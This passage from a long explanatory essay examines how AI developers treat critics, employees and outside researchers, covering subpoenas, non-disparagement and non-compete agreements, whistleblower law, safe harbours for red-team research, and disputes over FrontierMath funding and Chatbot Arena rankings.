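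James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that answering OpenAI's subpoenas would require expensive searches, and that fighting them would cost just as much. He thought OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved his three-person organisation thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

Johnston's lawyer told him he did not have to produce everything that was subpoenaed. But when he later tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. There is no sign that OpenAI intended this, but it leaves The Midas Project uninsured if another company takes legal action against it.

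Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, also objected to the subpoenas. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great", acknowledging a possible risk to his career, and warned against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He was speaking for himself and does not appear to have known more about the legal strategy than outsiders did, so his post is better evidence of how the subpoenas looked than of why OpenAI sent them.

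### X v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

Musk's own companies have sued critics. In the summer of 2023, X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that had published research saying X was failing to act on reports of hate speech. Musk had bought X in 2022, and it merged with xAI in 2025. X accused CCDH of collecting data from the site without permission as part of a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers, according to Engadget's *Judge dismisses X's lawsuit against anti-hate group*. X's claims included breach of contract and violation of a computer misuse law.

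Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's suit against CCDH on March 25, 2024. He pointed out that X had "carefully avoided saying" that CCDH's reports were defamatory. To win a defamation case, X would have had to show that the reports were false and that CCDH was at fault. X instead based its claims on how CCDH got the data, but sought damages for the money it had lost because advertisers read the reports.

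Breyer did not believe the data collection had harmed X's systems enough to explain the costs X claimed. He concluded that X wanted to punish CCDH for its criticism, "and perhaps in order to dissuade others", as quoted by YubaNet. Judges rarely reach conclusions about motive, though Breyer based this one on X's own complaint, without a trial.

X appealed the following month, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's X Corp Appeals Dismissal Of Lawsuit Against Anti-Hate Group*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported CCDH in court, says the dismissal set a precedent that protects critics (EFF), though one trial judge's decision does not bind other courts. X had also sued Media Matters, another watchdog, in Texas over a report about advertisements appearing beside pro-Nazi posts, and in August 2024 the judge let that suit proceed. Texas has an anti-SLAPP law, but federal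 courts there do not apply it to such cases, so a company can greatly improve its chances by choosing where to sue.

### Telling fact-finding from intimidation

Lawyers habitually ask for more than they need because they expect the other side to object, so a broad demand is weak evidence of bad intent. The method of delivery is even weaker evidence. Subpoenas normally have to be delivered by hand, so it is ordinary for a deputy to come to the door, though it alarms the recipient.

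Documents about Musk's payments could have helped OpenAI in court. Encode's discussions of SB 53 could not have shown much about Musk unless he took part in them, and OpenAI could have limited its request to discussions that included him. But the documents would have been useful to a company that lobbies on such laws. So would the names of former employees who had talked to The Midas Project.

OpenAI could have found out more cheaply by asking each group for a signed statement about money from Musk or Meta, and demanding documents only where the statement looked doubtful. Serving Calvin personally as well as Encode added pressure but probably very little evidence, since Encode would have held most of the relevant documents. OpenAI had a genuine question, but used it to demand far more than it needed from people who could barely afford to reply. That is an abuse of its greater power even if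 nobody at OpenAI meant to frighten anyone. The public evidence doesn't establish whether anyone did.

Meta received the same kind of demand in the same dispute, but it hardly seems to have been wronged. It had been in contact with Musk about the bid, has plenty of lawyers, and got what it wanted.

Comparing the harm a plaintiff alleges with the remedy it seeks can help show why it sued. X complained about data collection but sought compensation for the effects of criticism, which revealed that the criticism was its real grievance. Musk's two claims at trial were much more consistent, because someone who thinks a charity has enriched its managers would naturally want the money back. His offer to buy the charity's assets is hard to reconcile with those claims unless he could pay for them, and he could settle that question by producing the financing documents.

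Among the trade secret cases, xAI's suit against OpenAI came closer to intimidation than Apple's because xAI sued before looking for evidence, though it had some reason for alarm. OpenAI was more careful than xAI in its dispute with Apple. It asked the judge for time to investigate before deciding whether to file its own claims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*.

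## How developers restrict and punish their own researchers

OpenAI's subpoena to The Midas Project could have exposed former employees who had spoken to the group in confidence. Current employees have more to fear from a developer than a watchdog does, because the developer pays their salaries and decides which of their papers are published, and its shares often make up much of their wealth.

Competition gives a developer reasons to use its power over its researchers. They know the methods that put it ahead, and any of them could be working for a rival next year. They are also the people most likely to notice and report that the company has cut corners to get ahead.

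### What an outside offer is worth

Suppose a researcher's work is worth $1 million a year to her employer, and the best rival would pay her $600,000. Both sides gain if she stays for any salary between those figures. If they split the difference, she gets $800,000. If the employer stops rivals from hiring her, so that her best alternative is a $300,000 job outside the leading companies, splitting the difference gives her $650,000, which is $150,000 less for the same work.

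Dismissal also costs her more, because the gap between her salary and her alternative has grown from $200,000 to $350,000 a year. If she thinks reporting a safety problem carries a one in four chance of dismissal, the expected cost of reporting it rises from $50,000 to $87,500 for every year she would have stayed. Under an even split, each dollar cut from her outside offer lowers her pay by 50 cents and raises the cost of dismissal by 50 cents.

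If an employer can cancel $2 million of shares that a researcher has already earned, it keeps its power over her after she leaves, when it can no longer fire her.

The even split is an assumption. A famous researcher with several offers would get closer to the full $1 million, and someone whose visa depends on her employer would probably get less than the example suggests.

### The no-poach pacts

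From 2005 to 2009, some of Silicon Valley's largest companies secretly agreed to limit how they recruited each other's employees, which made it harder for those employees to get other job offers. Apple agreed with Google, Adobe and Pixar that neither side would "cold call" the other's staff, which means approaching people who have not applied for a job. Google had the same arrangement with Intel, and also promised not to cold call anyone at Intuit. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requires Six High Tech Companies to Stop Entering into Anticompetitive Employee Solicitation Agreements* (2010) describes internal "Do Not Call" lists and pacts managed by senior executives. The pacts covered all jobs in all locations, which the department considered broader than any joint project between the companies could require.

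Emails from a later lawsuit show executives enforcing the pacts personally. "If you hire a single one of these people, that means war," Apple's Steve Jobs warned, as Farnham (2014), in *In Their Own Words*, quotes him. In 2007 Jobs asked Eric Schmidt, who ran Google and sat on Apple's board, to stop recruiting an Apple engineer, according to Firstpost's *Company emails are key in Apple, Google hiring case*. Schmidt replied that the recruiter responsible would be "terminated within the hour", and Jobs sent back a smiley face. (The economist Matthew Gibson quotes this exchange in slides for his study of the pacts, Gibson, in *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley*, but dates it to 2005.)

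The arrangement also affected people who had left Apple. In 2006 Google wanted the programmer Jean-Marie Hullot, who had resigned from Apple, to run a new office in Paris. Google asked Steve Jobs for permission and dropped the plan after he wrote "We'd strongly prefer that you not hire these guys", India TV reports.

The Justice Department's settlement banned such agreements for five years but paid the workers nothing, so about 64,000 technical employees pursued a class action. Pixar, Lucasfilm and Intuit settled for $20 million, and in 2014 Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe offered $324.5 million. Judge Lucy Koh of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to approve that offer in *In re: High-Tech Employee Antitrust Litigation* (2014). The first three companies accounted for only 5% of the workers' total wages, so she calculated that the other four owed at least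 $380 million at the same rate. The average worker would have received about $3,750 under the rejected offer, although the workers' expert estimated their total losses at more than $3 billion.

Koh also found the emails persuasive. According to TechCentral.ie, she called Schmidt, Jobs and Intuit's chairman, Bill Campbell, "key players" and noted that Schmidt had fired at least two recruiters for breaking the agreements. The four companies raised their offer to $415 million, which she approved in September 2015, and the case never went to a jury. The companies admitted no guilt, according to IZA World of Labor's *Employer market power in Silicon Valley*.

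Adobe's lawyer had told the court that there was no evidence the pacts affected employees, because "It's not in the data". Gibson later found an effect in salaries that employees had reported to the website Glassdoor. He compared the colluding companies with others, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Cisco, before and after the government's investigation began in 2009, and estimates that the pacts cut salaries by 5.6%. The Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction* puts the loss at about $28,000 per worker over five years and at least $3.1 billion in total.

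The method assumes that pay at both groups of companies would otherwise have changed at the same rate, which is a strong assumption during a financial crisis. If the estimate is right, the $435 million the companies paid was about 14 cents for each dollar the workers lost, so a company that expected to be caught every time could still have profited.

Leading AI developers are unlikely to all agree not to recruit each other's researchers while they are bidding so heavily for them. Narrower agreements between business partners are more plausible. Apple and Google were partners when they made theirs, and several AI developers now own shares in one another or rent one another's computers.

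### OpenAI's exit agreements

Much of the pay at a private company like OpenAI is equity, a share of ownership that employees earn, or "vest", over several years. They normally keep vested equity whatever they do next. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company and telling them they could lose their vested equity if they refused. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed.

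Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Vox reported that OpenAI gave two others seven days to decide. When another former employee consulted a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat, telling him he might never be able to take part in its organised share sales. Because the shares did not trade on any exchange, exclusion could have made his equity close to worthless to him.

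Sam Altman apologised the day after Vox's first report, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo reports that Vox then obtained documents in which Altman and other senior executives had signed terms that put equity at risk. His signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause, because chief executives sign many documents that lawyers wrote. But the staff who handled departures knew, since they were telling people that refusing could affect their equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that the clause dated from 2019 and that he was responsible for not catching it sooner.

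On May 23, 2024, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel any vested equity or enforce the non-disparagement terms. It also removed those terms from its standard exit papers, according to NBC Los Angeles. It made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) says the release covered a majority of past employees.

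OpenAI admitted threatening to take back people's equity if they did not sign an agreement, but denied ever taking it. Even if it never did, the threat had its effect once people signed. This is the clearest case of coercion in the public record of AI developers, because the equity already belonged to the people threatened.

The agreements may have silenced people whose opinions governments rely on. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an outside count from 2024, listed more than 500 former employees who might have signed. By then, only five had said publicly that OpenAI had released them. Several people on the list were working on AI policy or safety testing, including leaders at the American and British government institutes that examine models like OpenAI's. The true number of signers could be higher or lower, because the list was incomplete and did not show who had signed. In April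 2025 twelve former employees filed a brief supporting Musk's case against OpenAI's restructuring, which they could hardly have done under the old terms.

### Anthropic's exit agreements

Anthropic also used non-disparagement terms. In 2024, after users of the internet forum LessWrong asked about them, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms since June 1, nine days after OpenAI's memo. He also said that the company had never tied them to vested equity.

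Someone who had signed a confidential agreement with Anthropic said that it explicitly forbade any mention of its existence. Sam McCandlish did not deny in his answer (*All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*) that Anthropic had used such agreements. He said that everyone who had signed one could now say so, but that Anthropic would keep to its mutual agreements.

Neel Nanda, a researcher who left Anthropic in 2022 after six months, had taken a cash payment and had no equity to lose. He now thinks he undervalued his freedom to speak, and says the company released him when he asked (Nanda, in *Neel Nanda's Shortform*).

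Paying someone to keep quiet is an offer rather than a threat, because people who refuse lose nothing they have already earned. Keeping the arrangement secret is harder to defend, because anyone who heard a former employee praise Anthropic, or noticed that former employees rarely complained, would have assumed they were free to criticize the company and could not have known otherwise.

### Non-competes at Google DeepMind

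Google DeepMind is based in London, and British courts, unlike California's, enforce reasonable non-competes. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that DeepMind barred some of its British AI staff from joining competitors for up to a year after they left, while still paying them. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft and was probably interested in hiring some DeepMind staff, wrote that people there contacted him in despair every week, asking how to escape. Google said that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests.

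A paid year off is far gentler than losing equity, but the pay doesn't make up for everything a researcher loses. Anthropic depends on models less than six months old, which shows how quickly the work moves. After a year away, a researcher's best knowledge would be out of date, which is what the employer wants. For the same reason, a six-month ban would probably protect most of the secrets that a twelve-month ban does.

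### Disputed departures

Timnit Gebru led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell until December 2020. She had co-written a paper on the dangers of large language models, including the energy they use, the prejudices they absorb from internet text and how easily their fluent answers mislead people. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. Gebru replied that she would remove her name if Google explained who had reviewed the paper and how, and that otherwise she would arrange a date to leave. She also emailed a group of colleagues, criticising the company's treatment of women and minorities. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, citing her email to colleagues.

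Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said she had resigned. He also said that the paper had arrived a day before its deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased.

The two sides agree on most of the events. She had offered to leave later, on certain conditions, but Google decided she would go that day. This makes her departure closer to a dismissal than a resignation, though it doesn't settle whether the paper or the email was the reason. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later apologised to staff for the distrust the episode had caused, but did not say that Google had been wrong to let her go. Competition is not the obvious explanation, because chatbots were not yet a business worth competing for.

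Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's team for controlling future, more powerful AI. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, reportedly for leaking information. Aschenbrenner says the "leak" was a document about safety and security planning, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He says OpenAI told him that it fired him, rather than just warning him, because of an earlier memo he had sent to some board members. The memo warned that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep foreign spies from stealing its secrets. OpenAI denies that the concerns he raised led to his departure.

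Both reasons could have played a part, since a company may discipline someone for sharing an internal document and also be glad of the excuse. Outsiders can't tell whether it would have treated a popular employee the same way for sharing the same document.

OpenAI faced a similar accusation in January 2026, when it fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. She had also raised concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, not for the concerns she had raised. She denies the discrimination. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower law, make the fair point that almost no one could prove retaliation in such a case, and that everyone still at the company can see this.

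The timing is weak evidence by itself. People in safety jobs regularly object to launches, so almost whenever one is dismissed, it will be soon after an objection.

### Research that stays inside the company

A developer can also keep its researchers but hold back their findings. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publishing rules, with a six-month delay for generative AI papers it considered strategic. Unnamed current and former staff said the company was reluctant to release work that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors' models. They also said it had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT for fear of seeming hostile to OpenAI. Google DeepMind said its rules preserved its teams' ability to publish, and a person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws.

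In December 2025, WIRED reported that at least two people had left OpenAI's economic research team because they thought the company had grown reluctant to publish findings about AI's harm to jobs. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team felt a tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. OpenAI responded that it had hired its first chief economist and widened the scope of its economic research.

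Delaying a paper so that rivals can't copy a method is ordinary business, and it harms researchers mainly by slowing their careers. Holding back a paper because its results are embarrassing is worse if the company still publishes the flattering ones, because readers then get a false picture even though each published paper is accurate. The two reports give too little information to show how often this happens. Without access to the rejected papers, outsiders can't tell whether a study was rejected because it was inconvenient or because it was bad.

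### The employers' case

Developers have secrets to protect. A researcher may leave with files worth years of work, as xAI says Xuechen Li did, and a foreign government might pay well for them. Aschenbrenner himself complained that OpenAI guarded its secrets too loosely. A developer that gives a new researcher costly computing time can also fairly expect some loyalty in return.

The usual argument for non-disparagement terms is that a former employee can tell one side of a story in public while the company can't reply without risking a lawsuit. Some former employees' criticism is also mistaken or driven by an unrelated grievance. Employees offered an ordinary severance deal can avoid the terms by turning down the money.

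These arguments support some restrictions far better than others. Confidentiality agreements protect secrets directly. Unvested equity gives people a reason to stay without punishing them. Paid non-competes also protect secrets, but they place a real burden on the researcher. A promise not to criticise the company protects almost no secrets that a confidentiality agreement doesn't already cover, because someone can call a company reckless without revealing how it trains its models. No-poach pacts have the weakest defence, since a researcher can still take her knowledge to a rival by applying for the job herself.

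### What protects researchers now

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They said that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked developers to stop punishing criticism about risk and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They wanted staff to be free to go public if those channels failed, but accepted that companies could protect trade secrets.

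The letter made few specific charges, a weakness that Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* discussed at the time. People who have signed confidentiality agreements can hardly publish the details that would make their case convincing, but without those details readers have to take much of it on trust. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, welcomed debate and already had an anonymous hotline.

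California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, was the first American law to specifically protect AI developers' staff. Developers may not retaliate against "covered employees" who report certain dangers, and the largest developers must provide an anonymous way to report them. An employee who sues must first show that a violation is more likely than not, and the company must then prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. Shifting the burden of proof would help someone in Aschenbrenner's position, because the company knows its own reasons and he can only guess at them. Courts can also make the company pay the employee's lawyers.

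The protection is narrow, however. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This excludes contractors and, if the law is read literally, engineers who discover a danger while working on something else. The law protects reports to managers and the authorities but not to journalists. It protects warnings about safety only if the danger is "catastrophic", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Critics say that lawmakers weakened the law until it no longer protected whistleblowers effectively (Khalid, 2026, *California's hi-tech whistleblower law falling short*).

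No researcher appears to have publicly invoked SB 53's protections in 2026, though some may have made reports through the anonymous channels. The law would probably have done little for the executive whom OpenAI fired that January, because concerns about child safety in a consumer product are unlikely to meet its threshold of catastrophic risk. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned the government.

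No general federal law protects whistleblowers at private companies. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only by government employees. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would apply much the same standard to AI companies. Employees would need only a reasonable belief that the danger was real, and companies could not force them into arbitration. The bill also covers former employees and independent contractors, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

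In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower terms. In late September Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and the bill was still pending in early November.

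A law of this kind would reduce what the researcher in the wage example loses by speaking up, since a court could make her employer compensate her for at least some of it. It could do less to help her find another job, because only a handful of companies do this work at the highest level, and she would have to apply to one of them as someone known for reporting her last employer.

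## How developers treat outside researchers: access, funding and credit

Outside researchers usually depend on a developer for access, even though they have no salary or shares that it can take back. Its best models run on its own servers, and it can close the accounts researchers use to reach them. Developers also pay for some of the tests that rank them. Recently they have begun to announce scientific discoveries, so they now compete with the scientists who use their models.

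### Who may test a model

In August 2021, Facebook closed the accounts of Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, New York University researchers who ran the Ad Observatory, a study of political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the advertisements Facebook showed them, along with its explanation of why they were seeing each one. The project found political advertisements that Facebook had failed to label. Facebook had told the researchers to stop collecting data in October 2020, shortly before the American presidential election. Edelson said the closures also cut off more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who got Facebook data through the project.

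Facebook said that the extension collected data about people who had not consented, and that it was following a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The researchers answered that these people were advertisers, whose names appear on the ads anyway. Two days after the ban, an FTC official wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order left room for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook then conceded that the order had not forced it to close the accounts. Facebook had some reason to be careful, since its Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal began with an academic's app. But the extension's code was public, so Facebook could have checked what the extension collected instead of shutting the project down.

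AI developers have even more control over their critics than Facebook had. The Ad Observatory could work through volunteers' browsers, but a chatbot's answers are private, and nobody can see many of them without an account. The account's usage policy normally forbids people to make the model produce dangerous or abusive material, so anyone who tests whether a model will explain how to make a weapon breaks the rules.

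Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reviewed the policies of seven developers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system to find its faults before someone hostile does.) They knew of accounts suspended during public interest research at four of the developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They describe only one case in detail, in which an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator would closely copy existing pictures. They say Midjourney suspended the artist's account several times without warning or explanation, and the artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions.

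Midjourney also warned users in its terms that if they knowingly infringed someone's rights and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". This is a fair warning to someone selling copied pictures, but it would also worry someone who makes a copy to prove that the tool can produce one.

Losing an account can end all of a researcher's projects on that model, including harmless ones. Longpre and colleagues say that many people therefore wait to see what happens to whoever goes first, or study milder faults, such as offensive text instead of offensive images. Others show their results only to close contacts. The threat of a ban deters honest people most. The distillers that Anthropic accused replaced their banned accounts with new ones under false names, which a university researcher could hardly do.

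This evidence comes from the researchers' own experience and from conversations with colleagues. It can't show how common suspensions are, and it leaves out anyone the rules deterred entirely. To protect anonymity, the paper gives no details of most suspensions, so outsiders can't check whether a developer had a good reason.

Researchers also fear lawsuits, although no leading developer is known to have sued an academic for testing its model. American law allows civil claims against people who access a computer without authorisation or get around the technical protection on copyrighted work. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued in court that the newspaper's tests of ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

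### The safe harbour proposal

Companies that want help finding security flaws often promise not to sue people who look for them responsibly. Longpre and colleagues want AI developers to extend this promise, known as a safe harbour, to every kind of model fault, and to add a second safe harbour to support it.

- **The legal safe harbour** is a promise not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research and follows published rules. Researchers must report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone, avoid harming users and keep details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days.

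- **The technical safe harbour** is a promise to make all reasonable efforts not to punish their accounts. The developer would offer independent review of research proposals and an open appeals process for suspensions. It would also promise not to limit research because the results might go against its interests.

The developer must not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. When Longpre and colleagues wrote, Meta's and Anthropic's promises to security researchers gave the companies "final and sole discretion" over that question, so a critic could not safely rely on those promises.

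Developers may object that attackers would pretend to be researchers, but Longpre and colleagues would protect only people who can show afterwards that they kept to the rules. This works well for insults and copied pictures but less well for instructions for a biological weapon, because by the time anyone checks who asked, the person has the answer. Their other suggestion is better for such cases. A university or non-profit would approve researchers in advance, and the developer could trace any misuse to the body that had vouched for them.

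OpenAI read an early draft of the proposal and widened its safe harbour to cover some academic safety research. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. Anthropic later began paying people who found general ways around its models' safeguards in areas such as biological weapons. Cohere, a Canadian developer, allows stress testing but makes no explicit legal promise. Even so, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Many of these companies had promised the White House in 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. In 2025 Longpre and others also proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and a way to pass each report to every developer whose models might share the flaw.

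In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs reward schemes for people who find software flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that voluntarily adopt it promise not to sue researchers, and to support them if someone else does. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control over their own schemes. OpenAI chooses its network of outside testers from applicants and decides when to call on them, in some cases for as little as five to ten hours a year.

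Anthropic asks people who find a vulnerability to notify the company before disclosing it. It says it fully supports their right to publish and only wants to agree on the timing, which is normal in computer security. The larger problem is that developers choose their testers, and testers who depend on being invited back have a reason to go easy on the company, even if it never asks them to. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's questions.

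### Who paid for FrontierMath

Developers advertise their models with scores on standard tests called benchmarks. In November 2024 Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The problems were new and unpublished, so no model could have been trained on them. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini solved less than 2% of them. In December OpenAI announced a new model, o3, which solved just over 25%, according to Fortune (2025).

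OpenAI had paid for Epoch's FrontierMath test. Epoch first disclosed this publicly in its paper's acknowledgments, around the time OpenAI unveiled o3, but didn't say what OpenAI had received in return. In January 2025 a contractor complained in a post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that most contributors had believed the questions and answers would stay private and that only Epoch would run the test.

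According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see the solutions to all but 50, a set Epoch was still finalising. Epoch may test any developer's model on FrontierMath, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI could therefore study a test that the public used to compare it with its rivals, while the rivals could not.

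OpenAI and Epoch share the blame for the secrecy. Under their contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. Epoch asked before the November launch, but OpenAI agreed only ahead of the o3 announcement. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and pointed to the contract. But Epoch concedes that the contract allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, and that many of them were never told. Epoch didn't lie to them, but any who objected to helping an AI company had no chance to refuse. Epoch has since promised to tell all contributors about funding and access before they start.

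Nobody has shown that OpenAI used its access to cheat. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed orally not to train on the problems. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said that the company downloaded them long after it had fixed o3's training data, and looked at the results only after choosing which version of o3 to announce. Outsiders cannot check either statement. The released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but OpenAI had probably used more computing power per question in its December test, and that test used a different version of o3.

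### Rehearsing for the leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, run by the company LMArena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million votes and 243 models. It found that some developers tested several unreleased versions of a model under false names and published only the score of the one they preferred. In March 2025, just before the release of Llama 4, Meta had 27 such versions on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had 10 over the first three months of the year, and academic laboratories had none.

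Testing many versions and reporting only the best raises a developer's score even if all the versions are equally good, because each score is partly luck. If luck varies scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, which corresponds to a margin of error of about 20, the best of 10 identical versions will score about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high. A rival that submits one version doesn't get this advantage.

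LMArena disputed much of the paper in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*:

| Point at issue | Singh and colleagues | LMArena |
|---|---|---|
| Who could test in private | A few favoured developers | Everyone, within the site's capacity, under a policy published in March 2024 |
| Gain from testing many versions | 50 to 100 points in a simulation | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, fading to zero as new votes arrive |
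| Two identical copies of a model | Scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between | The difference is within the margin of error |
| Share of the data going to open models | 8.9% to fully open ones | 40.9%, counting all models that anyone can download |
| Training on questions from the site | Raised the win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9% | That test has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it says little about human voters |

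LMArena is right about the simulation, whose result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions differ. The paper also gives conflicting figures, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, although testing more versions can't lower the expected best score. The dispute over open models is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues count downloadable models that are not fully open separately, at 29.7%, and these models and the fully open ones add up to 38.6%.

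LMArena's answer about the identical copies is weaker, because a developer that tests repeatedly is exploiting the margin of error. New votes do correct a lucky early score, but only after the press has covered the launch. LMArena accepted part of this criticism and promised that, if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The software developer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first reply had not addressed the main point, that publishing only the best score encourages developers to game the ranking.

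Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Many of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. Cohere started the study after noticing that voters saw one of its models less often than rival models. LMArena says it also helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, two to three times as many as it helped OpenAI or xAI test. LMArena wants to please its visitors, so it shows them the best models more often, and most of those models come from the largest developers.

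If the policy allowed private tests, Meta broke no rule by running 27 of them. It is easier to fault for then reaching second place with a version of Llama 4 that was tuned for conversation and differed from the one it released. Meta had labelled that version experimental, but LMArena said this was not what it expected of developers.

Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He was on bad terms with the company's AI leadership by then, and his remark does not amount to a company admission. In April 2025, Meta had denied a separate accusation that it trained Llama 4 on test questions.

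### Why scientists race

Scientists earn credit for a discovery mainly by publishing it first. Someone who publishes the same result a month later may have worked just as hard but has added little to what everybody knows. This custom makes scientists work fast and share what they find, but it also leads to bitter disputes, such as the one between Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz over calculus.

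Researchers who are beaten to a result lose less than people fear. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) studied teams that raced to work out the shape of the same protein. They found that the losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish, though they got less attention than the winners.

The fear of being beaten to a result is still enough to make scientists rush. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) models a scientist who can publish now or keep improving her work. Each extra month makes the result better but gives competitors another month to get there first. Important problems attract more competitors, so scientists rush them more.

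Hill and Stein tested the model on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive with objective measures of each structure's quality, such as how fine a detail the experiment could detect. They estimated each protein's importance from what scientists knew before starting work, then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of importance with those at the 10th. The more important proteins were 60% more likely to be part of a race, and scientists finished their structures over two months sooner. Those structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a random structure from the more important group would be better than a random one from the less important group only about 31% of the time.

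Structures of important proteins might be lower in quality simply because those proteins are harder to work out. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups that aim to map as many proteins as possible and care less about being first. Only about 20% of these groups' structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. The quality of their structures still fell with importance, but less steeply, which suggests that racing accounts for part of the drop. In a survey experiment, scientists who believed that a project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer checks.

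Later teams usually repaired the poor structures, but this normally took a new experiment costing about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion.

None of these scientists needed to be dishonest. Competition produces premature or careless announcements even without dishonesty, so such an announcement by an AI developer is weak evidence of bad intent. AI developers also have more reason to hurry than biologists, whose papers must pass peer review. A developer can announce a result on social media the same night, and investors will notice by morning.

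### The Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025 several developers had their models attempt that year's problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. Harmonic, one of those developers, said the IMO's board had asked it and other leading AI companies to hold back their results until July 28, according to a press report reposted as *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*. The delay was meant to keep attention on the students.

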